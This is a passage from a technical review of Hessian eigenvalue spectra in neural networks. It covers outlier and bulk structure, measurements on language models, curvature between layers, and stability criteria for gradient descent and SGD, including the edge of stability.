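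For networks with ReLU activations, computed Hessian spectra can also miss part of the curvature of the expected loss. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, illustrates this with one weight w. Let X be drawn from a standard normal distribution, and average max(0, X − w) over X. The average is a smooth function of w, and its second derivative is the normal density at w, about 0.40 at w = 0. For any single X, however, the function consists of two straight pieces, so its computed second derivative is 0, and averaging over any number of examples still gives 0.

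### From toy networks to image classifiers

The first exact spectra came from very small networks. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained networks to separate two clouds of points in the plane. After training, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, which gathered around zero. Enlarging the network from 18 to 434 weights added eigenvalues near zero but left the number of outliers at two. The two outliers grew when the clouds overlapped more. The eigenvalues concentrated at zero as training progressed.

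A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues tested this division between bulk and outliers more systematically in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017). Using 1,000 images of handwritten digits, they varied the size of the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units. The largest eigenvalues kept the same profile, while the number of small ones grew with the network. They then trained networks of 4,000 to 5,500 weights on synthetic data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, and reported as many outliers as classes.

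The appendix of the 2017 paper shows a less exact match between the number of outliers and the number of classes. If the boundary is set at the largest gap between successive eigenvalues, ReLU networks trained by gradient descent have 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50 outliers for the five class counts. With tanh, a smoother activation, there are 2, 2, 2 and 3 for the first four. Other rules for setting the boundary give different counts. The number of classes is a good first guess at the number of outliers, but the boundary is not always sharp enough to count them.

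Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, after training it on several standard datasets of up to 50,000 examples. The spectrum had a large concentration at zero and roughly one outlier per class. Some eigenvalues were negative, even after hundreds of passes through the data.

The Gauss–Newton split helps to identify where the outliers and the bulk of the spectrum come from. For classification, the first term becomes JᵀAJ, where A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The second term still combines the output errors with the network's own second derivatives. Papyan measured the spectra of the two terms separately for VGG11 on handwritten digits. The outliers appeared only in the first term, at about the same positions as in the full Hessian. Most of the bulk came from the second term.

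Sagun and colleagues had argued that the second term is negligible late in training, as long as the errors are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. Papyan found that it was never negligible and was sometimes the larger of the two. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, the rank bound implies that at least 98% of the eigenvalues of VGG11's Gauss–Newton term are exactly zero. The second term adds a small curvature in many of these directions, and when Papyan measured it on test images, the curvature was almost equally often positive and negative. The number of eigenvalues of a given size fell off as a power of that size, with a fitted exponent between 2.2 and 2.7. The bulk of a trained classifier's spectrum therefore consists partly of small nonzero eigenvalues, so its size overstates the number of flat directions.

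### Spectra of language models

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of the small Hessian eigenvalues of a language model. The team trained a model with 150 million weights, not counting its input and output embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They ran the Lanczos method for very many steps at checkpoints during training and resolved eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude, with error bounds.

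The spectrum often had two parts. The size of the upper part was set by the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and this part came mainly from the output layer, which assigns a score to every token. Predicting the next token is classification with one class per token, so this resembles the pattern in image classifiers with thousands of classes instead of ten. Below it was a long tail in which the eigenvalues shrank as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about 1. The tail was the same for all batch sizes tested, and it did not change when the weights were rescaled as they are in Adam, a common optimizer. Within the range that could be resolved, the eigenvalues never dropped abruptly to zero.

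Granziol and Juarev measured much larger models, but in far less detail. The largest was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They ran ten Lanczos steps on 64-token passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not reorthogonalize the Lanczos vectors because storing them all would have taken too much memory. Meterez and colleagues point out that 10 to 20 steps resolve the tails of a spectrum poorly. Ten steps can give a useful estimate of the extreme eigenvalues, but are too few to determine whether the large model has the same power-law tail as the small one.

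The result also depends on ε, the distance between the two gradient evaluations. On a model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found clear outliers for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. The 120-billion-parameter run used 0.0001, the lower end of the range that worked for the small model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave consistent spectra over the same range, which is some reassurance. On the smallest model, using 30 times as much text from the training distribution barely changed the spectrum.

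### Curvature between layers

Many methods that use curvature ignore interactions between different parts of a network. The optimizer K-FAC approximates curvature one layer at a time, and GPTQ, which compresses models by storing weights at lower precision, handles small groups of weights independently. Both treat the Hessian, or a related curvature matrix, as block-diagonal, meaning they set every entry outside the diagonal blocks to zero.

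Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation with one block per layer. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector v and took the part of the result for one layer. Then they set v to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. If layers did not interact, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

For Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers, the block-diagonal approximation to the Hessian-vector product had an average relative error of 0.94 and an average cosine of 0.31. Replacing the product with zero would give a relative error of 1, so the approximation was barely better than no estimate. For a random vector v, the squared cosine is roughly the diagonal block's share of the sum of squared entries in that layer's rows of the Hessian. Here that share is about a tenth, so the blocks connecting a layer to the other 27 hold about nine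 tenths.

For a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the relative error averaged 1.21 and the cosine was close to 0. The second product is one of the terms that add up to the first, so with a random v the two should on average point partly in the same direction, and the error should not average much above 1. Noise in the finite differences would push the cosine toward 0 and the error above 1. The code result may therefore partly reflect measurement error, while the Qwen figures are about what we would expect from real interactions between layers.

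Other work finds that Hessians are nearly block-diagonal, but with much smaller blocks. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that a block within a layer usually contains the incoming weights of a single neuron. In a transformer, some blocks correspond to an attention head, one of the parallel units that relate tokens to each other. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this structure emerges as the number of classes grows, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initial weights. These results don't contradict the Qwen measurement, because neurons in the same layer can interact weakly even if the layer interacts strongly with other layers.

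Many tiny Hessian entries can also combine to produce a large eigenvalue. Granziol computed one column of the Hessian of Pythia-12B, a language model with about 12 billion weights, and found that 94% of its entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸ in magnitude. Granziol takes this as evidence that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. But a matrix of that size with every entry equal to 10⁻⁸ would have an eigenvalue of about 120, so entries this small cannot be discarded without checking their combined effect.

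### Negative eigenvalues and hallucination

The spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model contained very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorized the text. They suggest that this may bear on hallucination, in which language models produce false statements, because a model cannot perfectly recall text it has not memorized. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on and lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of text.

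A negative eigenvalue shows that the weights are not at a minimum of the loss on the text used for the measurement. But a model without negative eigenvalues has not necessarily memorized that text. For example, the two-weight model with targets 1, 2 and 3 for the same input gets two of the three examples wrong at its minima, where xy = 2, even though both Hessian eigenvalues are nonnegative there. A model that has memorized its data can also have negative eigenvalues, as the original two-weight model does just beyond its hyperbola, where the loss is almost zero.

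Granziol's measurements on Pythia-12B come closest to an experimental test. The model was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte dataset. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues when computed on a small sample of the Pile, but they disappeared on a larger sample. On Wikipedia text, which Granziol describes as data the model had not trained on, the negative eigenvalues remained large as the sample grew.

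The negative eigenvalues vanished on the Pile even though the model had not memorized it, since 12 billion weights can't store most of 800 gigabytes of text. This result therefore doesn't establish a link with memorization. A simpler reading is that training had brought the weights close to a minimum of the average loss on the Pile, but not of the loss on other text. The Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the contrast between the Pile and other text isn't clean, and differences in formatting may matter as much as whether the model has seen the content.

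Neither paper measured hallucination, so negative eigenvalues are not yet evidence about it, and they are only weak evidence about memorization. A direct test for hallucination would compare curvature on particular facts with how often the model gets them wrong, controlling for the loss on those facts.

### Data, depth or symmetry

The oldest explanation for the pattern of bulk and outliers is the class structure of the data. In simplified form, the Gauss–Newton term is the average of ggᵀ over the examples, where g is the gradient of an output with respect to the weights. If examples of the same class have similar gradients, each g is a class average plus a small deviation. The average of ggᵀ splits into a part built from the C class averages, which has rank at most C, and a part that measures the scatter within classes. When the class averages are large compared with the scatter, there are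 about C outliers.

Papyan tested this on VGG11 by subtracting a matrix built from class averages, which removed the outliers from the Gauss–Newton term and left the rest of its spectrum in place. Granziol also found that a trained language model, with the same weights, had outliers on real news text but not on random data.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Data* that outliers can arise even if the data have no dominant directions. They study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L matrices in sequence with no activation function. The inputs vary equally in all directions, and the target map treats r of these directions equally and ignores the others.

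A product of L single weights, with loss ½(x₁x₂⋯x_L − 1)², shows the effect of depth. When every weight is 1, the gradient of the product consists of L ones, so the sharpness is L. For L = 2, this is the sharpness of 2 at (1, 1) in the two-weight model. In the matrix version, all L layers contribute to the curvature for changes within the r directions that the network uses. For changes that connect a used direction to an unused one, only the first or the last layer contributes. The nonzero eigenvalues therefore form two groups, with those in the upper group L times as large as those in the lower.

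As predicted, a simulation with three layers and r = 4 gave 16 eigenvalues in the upper group and 72 in the lower, with the upper eigenvalues about 3 times as large as the lower ones. This ratio also followed the number of layers as it increased from 2 to 7, with and without a tanh activation. The proof requires special initial weights that are aligned with the target.

This doesn't account for the main feature of measured spectra. Deng and colleagues leave out zero eigenvalues, so their "bulk" is the lower group of nonzero ones. In their three-layer network with 920 weights, 832 eigenvalues, about 90%, are zero and so belong to neither group. The predicted gap is also modest. A factor of 100 would take 100 layers, while measured eigenvalues span far more than two orders of magnitude. The result does establish that a gap can arise without unbalanced data, which is all that Deng and colleagues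 set out to prove.

Arjevani offers a third explanation, based on symmetry. If a k-by-k matrix stays the same under any reordering of its k coordinates, it has one value a everywhere on the diagonal and another value b everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are then a + (k − 1)b, which occurs once, and a − b, which occurs k − 1 times. Symmetry alone forces many eigenvalues to be equal. If the symmetry is only approximate, the equal eigenvalues separate slightly and form a cluster.

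Real networks rarely have such a symmetry exactly. Arjevani therefore looks for a similar problem that does, for instance by removing some of the network's biases, the constants each neuron adds to its input. In one example, a three-layer ReLU network with 18 weights separates two clouds of points. Without the final biases it has 16 weights, and at certain minima its Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal ones. Restoring the biases gives 12 zeros, one remaining pair and four single eigenvalues. The pairs come from combining symmetries of the network's derivatives with symmetries of the data, not from the familiar symmetries of the weights, such as rescaling or swapping neurons.

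With k clouds, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 separate outliers, almost the same count as the class-based explanation gives. But symmetry also covers cases that are harder to explain otherwise. In a regression problem with a single output and no classes, Arjevani finds a number of outliers proportional to the number of inputs. A large group of zero eigenvalues persists even when the examples outnumber the weights, although the rank bound then implies none. The pattern also appears in networks too small for arguments based on very large random matrices to apply.

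The detailed symmetry results are for three-layer networks and artificial data, and Arjevani gives only brief sketches for larger architectures such as transformers. No one knows which symmetric problem, if any, is close enough to a language model trained on real text to explain its spectrum. For classifiers, the evidence that class structure produces the outliers is more direct, because removing the class averages removes the outliers. Symmetry is the better candidate explanation for zero eigenvalues that remain when data are plentiful. Both explanations can be right, since the structure of the data is part of what makes a problem symmetric.

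### How flat the bulk is

Whatever the cause, the curvature is extremely uneven. In Granziol's ten-step run on Wikipedia text, the eigenvalues away from zero make up less than a billionth of the spectrum, or about 50 of 70 billion directions. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single random vector, but even if it were off by a factor of 100, nearly every direction would still be in the bulk near zero.

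Whether a direction in the bulk counts as flat depends on how long training lasts. Podorozhny calls a direction flat if the magnitude of its curvature is less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. If gradient descent runs with the sharpness exactly at the stability threshold 2/η, a direction with a thousandth of that curvature has a multiplier of 0.998, so a displacement along it halves about every 350 steps. Over a run of 100,000 steps, that direction is not flat. For a displacement to lose less than a tenth of its size over the whole run, the curvature would have to be below about one two-millionth of the sharpness. The deep measurements by Meterez and colleagues come close to resolving values that small, but measurement runs of ten steps do not.

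Even a perfectly measured zero eigenvalue does not determine whether the loss is constant in that direction, as the quartic examples showed, or how far one can move before the loss rises. In the two-weight model, the hyperbola and the straight line along the zero eigenvector leave the point (1, 1) in the same direction, and the same Hessian describes the start of both. The loss stays at zero however far one follows the hyperbola. Along the straight line it grows as s⁴/8, where s is the distance travelled, reaching about 0.00001 at s = 0.1 and 0.125 at s = 1.

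Large eigenvalues can also describe the curvature over only a short distance. Granziol's 70-billion-weight model had an eigenvalue of about −82,000. If that curvature stayed constant, moving a distance s along the eigenvector would lower the loss by 41,000s², apart from any effect of the gradient. A loss of 3 would reach zero at a distance of less than 0.009. Since the loss can't become negative, the curvature has to change within that distance.

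Finding out how far a flat region extends requires evaluating the loss away from the point where the Hessian was measured. Sagun and colleagues did this in their 2017 paper with AlexNet, an image classifier. They trained it in batches of 1,000 images and then continued from the same weights in batches of 32, which raised the accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss had no barrier along the straight line between the final weights of the two stages, even though it had jumped when training resumed, as if the weights had to leave one valley to reach another.

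## When a minimum on a continuum counts as stable

The classical test requires every multiplier at a minimum to lie inside the unit circle. A minimum on a manifold of minima cannot pass this test, because every tangent direction has a multiplier of exactly 1 at any learning rate. Chemnitz and colleagues conclude that the classical condition "is never satisfied" in the overparameterized case.

Training can still settle on the manifold when a minimum fails this test. The test requires the weights to return to the point they were pushed from, which is too strict when every neighbouring point on the manifold is an equally good minimum.

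### Convergence to a nearby minimum

Chemnitz and colleagues therefore change the definition. They call a minimum stable if, for every patch of the manifold around it, however small, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to some point in the patch has positive volume. If the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, for example, training then has a positive probability of ending in any given patch around a stable minimum.

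The patch is needed because a random starting point has probability zero of converging to any one exact minimum. In the two-weight model at a small learning rate, the starting points that converge to exactly (1, 1) lie on curves, which have no area, while those that converge to the short arc between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 fill a region of the plane.

Under this definition, a minimum is stable if every normal multiplier has modulus below 1, and unstable if any has modulus above 1. The Morse–Bott condition makes all normal curvatures positive, so a minimum is stable if its sharpness is less than 2/η. This is the classical inequality, but here it describes only transverse stability, meaning stability against perturbations off the manifold.

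Higher-order terms decided the outcome in earlier examples with a multiplier of 1, but they don't here. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) uses coordinates in which v is the position along the manifold and w is the displacement away from it. Every point with w = 0 is a fixed point, so the part of the update that linearization omits must vanish there. Close enough to the minimum, its size is at most δ|w| for any chosen δ > 0.

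Suppose the largest normal multiplier has modulus m < 1. Each step then multiplies |w| by at most γ = m + δ, which is still below 1 for small δ, and moves v by at most δ|w|. Summing the geometric series bounds the total movement along the manifold by δ|w₀|/(1 − γ), where w₀ is the initial displacement, so the weights converge close to where they started. The argument fails for x²/2 − y⁴ because the omitted term 4ηy³ is nonzero on the y-axis away from the origin, so the points there are not fixed.

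If a normal multiplier has modulus above 1, gradient descent stays nearby and converges only from starting points on a surface of zero volume. A run could still start far away and land exactly on the manifold. At η = 0.5 in the two-weight model, a run starting at x = (√22 + √2)/2 ≈ 3.05 and y = (√22 − √2)/2 ≈ 1.64 lands in one step on the minimum near (−0.22, −4.47), where the sharpness is 20 and the normal multiplier is −9. The run would stay there in exact arithmetic, but on a computer a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow ninefold per step and reach order 1 in about 17 steps.

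To give such accidents probability zero, Chemnitz and Engel assume that the update map never maps a set of positive volume to one of zero volume, and that the initial distribution gives zero probability to exactly the sets of zero volume. They also assume that J, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, has full rank at every zero-loss solution. Their theorem does not cover the case where the sharpness equals 2/η. Since sharpness varies continuously along the manifold, most such points should have stable minima arbitrarily close by, which would make them stable under the patch definition too.

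### The learning rate determines which minima are reachable

For an isolated minimum, the inequality shows how small the learning rate η must be for training to settle there. On a continuum, some minima are stable and others unstable at the same learning rate. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore treat the inequality as a condition on the minimum, which must be flat enough for the learning rate in use.

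In the two-weight model, the range of stable minima narrows as η increases. At η = 0.1, the stable minima are those with |x| between about 0.22 and 4.47. The range shrinks to 0.52 to 1.93 at η = 0.5, and to 0.79 to 1.26 at η = 0.9. Above η = 1 there are no stable minima, because the sharpness is at least 2 everywhere on the hyperbola.

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) measured the sharpness of the solutions that gradient descent found at different learning rates. They trained a network with about 900,000 weights on FashionMNIST clothing images and one with about 71,000 weights on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. They trained each network on 1,000 images until the squared loss fell below 0.0001. The table gives averages over five random initializations.

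| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

No solution is sharper than the threshold, as the theorem predicts. All but one are also within about 10% of it, which the theorem does not predict. Much flatter minima exist, since training with larger learning rates finds them. Wu, Ma and E tentatively suggest that solutions cluster near the threshold because sharp minima are far more numerous than flat ones. Cohen and colleagues later found that sharpness rises during training. This offers another explanation, that sharpness stops rising once it reaches the threshold.

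The threshold also changes with the learning rate η. Practitioners often lower η towards the end of training, which makes sharper minima stable again. The largest learning rate in a run therefore does not by itself limit the sharpness of the final weights.

### An escape from an unstable minimum

Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate the theorem with gradient descent on the two-weight model at η = 0.5, starting from (2.5, 0.41). The nearest part of the hyperbola is around (2.5, 0.4), where the sharpness is 6.41, above the threshold of 4.

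Their caption gives the loss as (1 − xy)², but the calculation below uses ½(xy − 1)². Without the factor ½, all the curvatures double, the smallest sharpness on the hyperbola becomes exactly 4, and no minimum is strictly stable at this learning rate.

Multiplying out the updates of x and y gives the error e = xy − 1 after one step:

e → e · [1 − η(x² + y²) + η²e(1 + e)]

Close to the hyperbola, e is small and the bracket is nearly equal to the normal multiplier 1 − η(x² + y²), which is about −2.2 here. The errors are

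0.025, −0.055, 0.121, −0.267, 0.577, −1.23

Each error is a little over twice as large as the one before and has the opposite sign. Linear theory predicts −1.30 for the last error, which is only about 6% off even though the error's magnitude exceeds 1. Three steps later, the theory predicts an error of magnitude 14, but the actual error is −0.994.

By then the weights are at about (−0.04, −0.14), close to the saddle at the origin. The loss has negative curvature there along the diagonal x = y, so the weights' component in that direction grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. Since both weights are negative, they move toward the other branch of the hyperbola and converge near (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2.

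Linear theory correctly predicts that the weights will leave and how fast, but not where they will go. A small change in the starting point can lead to a very different destination. From (2.5, 0.42), the weights also escape, but they end near (0.96, 1.04), on the branch where they began. Both destinations are stable minima, and we can't tell from the multipliers at the starting point which one gradient descent will find.

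### Random multipliers in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples. A zero-loss minimum remains a fixed point because the gradient of every example's loss vanishes there. With one example per batch, a step on example i multiplies a small displacement along a single normal direction by 1 − ηaᵢ, where aᵢ is the curvature of that example's loss. The multiplier is now random because each step draws a new example.

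SGD can leave a minimum at which gradient descent would settle. Wu, Ma and E construct a one-weight loss from two examples, with minima at 0 and 1. The average curvature is 2 at both minima. Each example has curvature 2 at 0, but at 1 the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. The paper prints half these values because of a differentiation error. With learning rate η = 0.7, each gradient descent step near either minimum multiplies the displacement from it by −0.4, so gradient descent can converge to either. Near 1, an SGD step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws. In their simulations, SGD always left 1 and converged to 0.

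Researchers have formalized stability for SGD in several ways. Wu, Ma and E require the average squared displacement to stay bounded. For one direction, this mean-square condition is

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

where a is the average of the aᵢ and s their standard deviation, which they call non-uniformity. The first term is the squared multiplier of gradient descent, so SGD always has the stricter condition. In particular, s can be at most 1/η. A later review, E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, states the looser bound 2/η.

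Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, require only convergence in probability, meaning that the probability that the weights are farther than any fixed distance from the minimum must go to zero. In one direction, the linearized process converges in this sense exactly when the average of ln|1 − ηaᵢ| is negative. This is because the logarithm of the displacement after t steps is a sum of t independent draws, and by the law of large numbers the sum eventually has the same sign as their average.

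With many normal directions, the multipliers become matrices, and their product depends on the order in which SGD draws the examples. The Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the product's size, replaces the average logarithm. It takes the same value for almost every random sequence. Ziyin and colleagues show that the linearized process converges in probability if the exponent is negative and does not if it is positive.

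Chemnitz and Engel prove that the sign of this exponent also determines stability for the full nonlinear process. If the exponent is negative, SGD has a positive probability of ending in any given patch around the minimum, but if it is positive, there is a patch around the minimum in which SGD has zero probability of ending. To prove the second result, they find a small power p such that the average of 1/|w|ᵖ, suitably weighted by direction, shrinks at each step while the weights remain nearby. If the weights stayed nearby forever, that average could not fall below a fixed positive number, so the weights must leave.

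The theorem covers networks with one output and batches of one example. It also requires a "regular" minimum, which excludes a few special cases, such as minima where the examples fall into two groups with mutually perpendicular gradients. The exponent can be computed from the N-by-N matrix of inner products between the examples' gradients, without the full Hessian. Chemnitz and Engel leave open how the exponent changes as a network trains.

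### A case where the criteria disagree

The two-weight model needs a second example to show the difference. Let the inputs be √0.4 and √1.6, with each target equal to its input. Both examples are fit when xy = 1, and the average loss is still ½(xy − 1)², so gradient descent behaves as before. But the losses on the individual examples have curvatures of 0.4 and 1.6 times the sharpness. At η = 0.5, the multipliers at four minima are as follows.

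| Minimum | Sharpness | Gradient descent | SGD, by example | Root mean square | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.6 or −0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (1.8, 0.56) | 3.55 | −0.77 | 0.29 or −1.84 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | −1.13 | 0.15 or −2.4 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| (2.5, 0.4) | 6.41 | −2.21 | −0.28 or −4.13 | 2.93 | 1.08 |

SGD is stable in mean square if the root mean square of its multipliers is below 1, and in probability if the geometric mean of their sizes is below 1. Under SGD, minima are stable in mean square up to a sharpness of 2.94 and in probability up to 6.25, while under gradient descent they are stable up to 4. SGD therefore converges in probability to the minimum at (2, 0.5), which gradient descent cannot reach, although SGD's mean squared displacement grows without limit.

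After 20 steps of the linearized dynamics at (2, 0.5), the median displacement has shrunk to about 0.00004 times its initial size, while the average squared displacement has grown by a factor of 1.7 billion. About 92% of that average comes from a single sequence, out of about a million possible ones, in which all 20 draws are the steeper example.

The mean-square criterion therefore gives great weight to rare excursions, which matter less the closer SGD starts to the minimum. At (2, 0.5), the average of the multiplier's size raised to the power 0.587 is 1, and a standard inequality for such processes implies that at most 2% of runs ever get 1,000 times as far from the minimum as they started. SGD will probably converge if it starts extremely close, but if it starts only moderately close, a few draws of the steep example can carry it out of the region where linearization holds.

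Under stability in probability, raising the learning rate η can also make an unstable minimum stable again. For two examples with squared inputs 0.1 and 1.9, the linearized process is stable when η times the sharpness is below 1.12, unstable between 1.12 and 9.4, and stable again from 9.4 to 10.5. When this product is 10, five times the limit for gradient descent, each draw of the example with squared input 1.9 multiplies the error by −18, until a draw of the other example multiplies it by 0. In an actual network, the weights would probably be far from the minimum before that happened.

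Ziyin and colleagues developed the criterion mainly for saddles where the gradient noise vanishes. Suppose the curvature along some direction is 1 for half the examples and −1.2 for the rest. The average is negative, so gradient descent moves away from the saddle. But at η = 0.9, each SGD step multiplies the displacement along that direction by either 0.1 or 2.08. The geometric mean of these multipliers is 0.46, so SGD converges to the saddle in probability. A mean-square analysis would miss this because the mean square grows at any saddle.

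### Batch size and the experimental evidence

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the exact mean-square threshold for any batch size. For a single direction it is

η = 2a / (a² + ps²), where p = (n − B) / (B(n − 1))

with n training examples and B in each batch. When n is much larger than B, p is about 1/B. They prove that SGD has the same threshold as a process that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full gradient step otherwise. At a batch size of 32, about 3% of the steps would use a single example. Smaller batches can lower the threshold but never raise it.

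With many directions, the exact threshold depends on an eigenvalue of a matrix with D² rows, where D is the number of weights. This matrix is too large to use for a network, so Mulayoff and Michaeli use bounds in their experiments. They trained networks with one hidden layer on part of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They started with large weights, so that the nearest minimum was in the unstable region, and raised the learning rate gradually so that the weights could leave the region without diverging. For batches of 32 or more, the final sharpness was nearly 2/η, as it would be for gradient descent. For batches of one or two, the final sharpness was much lower, and the weights stopped at the mean-square threshold over a wide range of learning rates.

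This is evidence that the mean-square criterion is useful in practice. Every mean-square stable minimum is also stable in probability, so the result doesn't contradict the Lyapunov theorem. But weights leaving a sharp region could in principle have stopped earlier, at minima that are stable only in probability. Mulayoff and Michaeli add that stability in probability predicts convergence far beyond the threshold of gradient descent, but extensive experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by another group did not show such convergence. The probability that SGD reaches a minimum can be positive but too small to notice.

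Wu, Ma and E tested their criterion by switching from gradient descent to SGD. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 found a solution on FashionMNIST with non-uniformity 45.2. The criterion allows at most about 10 for batches of one and 20 for batches of four, and SGD left the solution with both batch sizes. They repeated the test after adding 200 images with random labels, and the new solution had non-uniformity 51.7. SGD stayed with batches of 100, for which the limit is about 100. These predictions go beyond their theorem, which in several dimensions gives only a sufficient condition for stability, so exceeding the limit does not prove that a minimum is unstable.

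At a minimum with positive loss, the examples' gradients cancel only on average, so SGD keeps moving. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that if no example's own Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, the same threshold determines whether the weights' spread stays bounded outside the zero-eigenvalue directions. Well below the threshold, the mean squared distance from the minimum, measured outside the zero-eigenvalue directions, is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, which helps explain why reducing η lowers the loss. Along the zero-eigenvalue directions, the linearized weights can wander indefinitely.

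### Whether linearization is valid in flat directions

All these criteria rely on a linear approximation, which is open to objection because the minima are degenerate. Wu, Wang and Su (2022) raise this objection to their own analysis in *The alignment property of SGD noise*.

They respond by measuring stability by the loss instead of the distance to the minimum. They call a minimum stable if the expected loss under the linearized dynamics stays below a constant multiple of its initial value. Movement in a flat direction does not change the loss, so it cannot make a minimum unstable in this sense. They also argue that SGD noise acts mostly in sharp directions, where the quadratic approximation is valid. They support the argument with experiments and leave a rigorous version to future work.

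In the linearized model, the gradient noise near a zero-loss minimum is exactly normal to the manifold of minima. This is because the loss gradient for example i is (gᵢ·δ)gᵢ, where δ is the displacement from the minimum and gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that example, and each gᵢ is normal to the manifold.

The size of the noise matters too. It grows with the loss, so a step that raises the loss also makes the next step noisier. Wu, Wang and Su summarize the direction and size of the noise in an alignment factor μ, and prove that SGD is unstable whenever

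‖H‖ > (1/η)√(B/μ)

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and μ is a lower bound on the alignment factor. The expected loss then grows exponentially. In the experiments, ten steps were enough to reach a high loss from a solution found by gradient descent. If the noise had a fixed maximum size, the loss could grow only linearly. If the noise were spread evenly over all directions, most of it would fall in flat directions and have little effect.

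In the example with squared inputs 0.4 and 1.6, μ is 0.36 and the bound allows sharpness up to 3.33 at η = 0.5. The exact mean-square limit is 2.94. The bound is looser because it includes the instability from noise but leaves out the contribution of the average gradient.

Chemnitz and Engel later rigorously answered the objection for regular zero-loss minima, though they defined stability by where SGD converges instead of by the loss. They bound the omitted terms by δ|w| for the update from each single example, so the approximation error vanishes on the manifold for SGD as well. The bound depends on J having full rank, so the proof does not apply on the split-neuron branch that Luo and colleagues studied.

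It also does not apply to cross-entropy, which has no zero-loss manifold at finite weights. Wu, Ma and E point out that the Hessian vanishes as the cross-entropy loss approaches its minimum. For this reason, both they and the team of Mulayoff and Michaeli trained their classifiers on the squared loss.

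## Training at the edge of stability and the failure of the quadratic forecast

The stability criteria so far concern where training can converge. Before then, the loss is still falling and the Hessian is still changing. Cohen and colleagues studied this phase by measuring the sharpness throughout each run. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, so that random batches could not obscure the effect of the learning rate.

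### Sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold

Cohen and colleagues' main example is the network with 656,000 weights described earlier, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used the squared loss and η = 2/600, which gives a stability threshold of 600, and the sharpness stayed below it for the whole run. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose continually until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly. They call the sharpness's tendency to rise progressive sharpening.

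At larger learning rates, the sharpness rises in the same way until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value for the rest of training. The loss falls at every step until the sharpness reaches 2/η. After that, it rises on some steps but still declines over longer stretches. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rise and level off near 2/η.

To test whether the learning rate η was limiting the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues lowered η during a run. They trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps, by which time the sharpness had settled near 200, and then switched to η = 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and leveled off near the new threshold of 300.

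A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but can make training very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier on all of CIFAR-10 with a close numerical approximation to gradient flow, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep the stability threshold 2/η above that peak, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it finished in 329 steps, although the threshold was only 12.5.

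Setting η to the inverse of the current sharpness, as textbooks advise, also worked badly because the learning rate kept falling as the sharpness rose. Fixing η at the inverse of the initial sharpness trained the network much faster, even though the loss often increased from one step to the next.

The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and for a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. For many of these networks, gradient descent closely followed gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η. On the transformer, gradient descent departed from gradient flow earlier, but the sharpness still settled near 2/η.

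### When sharpness does not rise

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With a certain scaling of the weights, the Hessian stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, so there is no sharpening.

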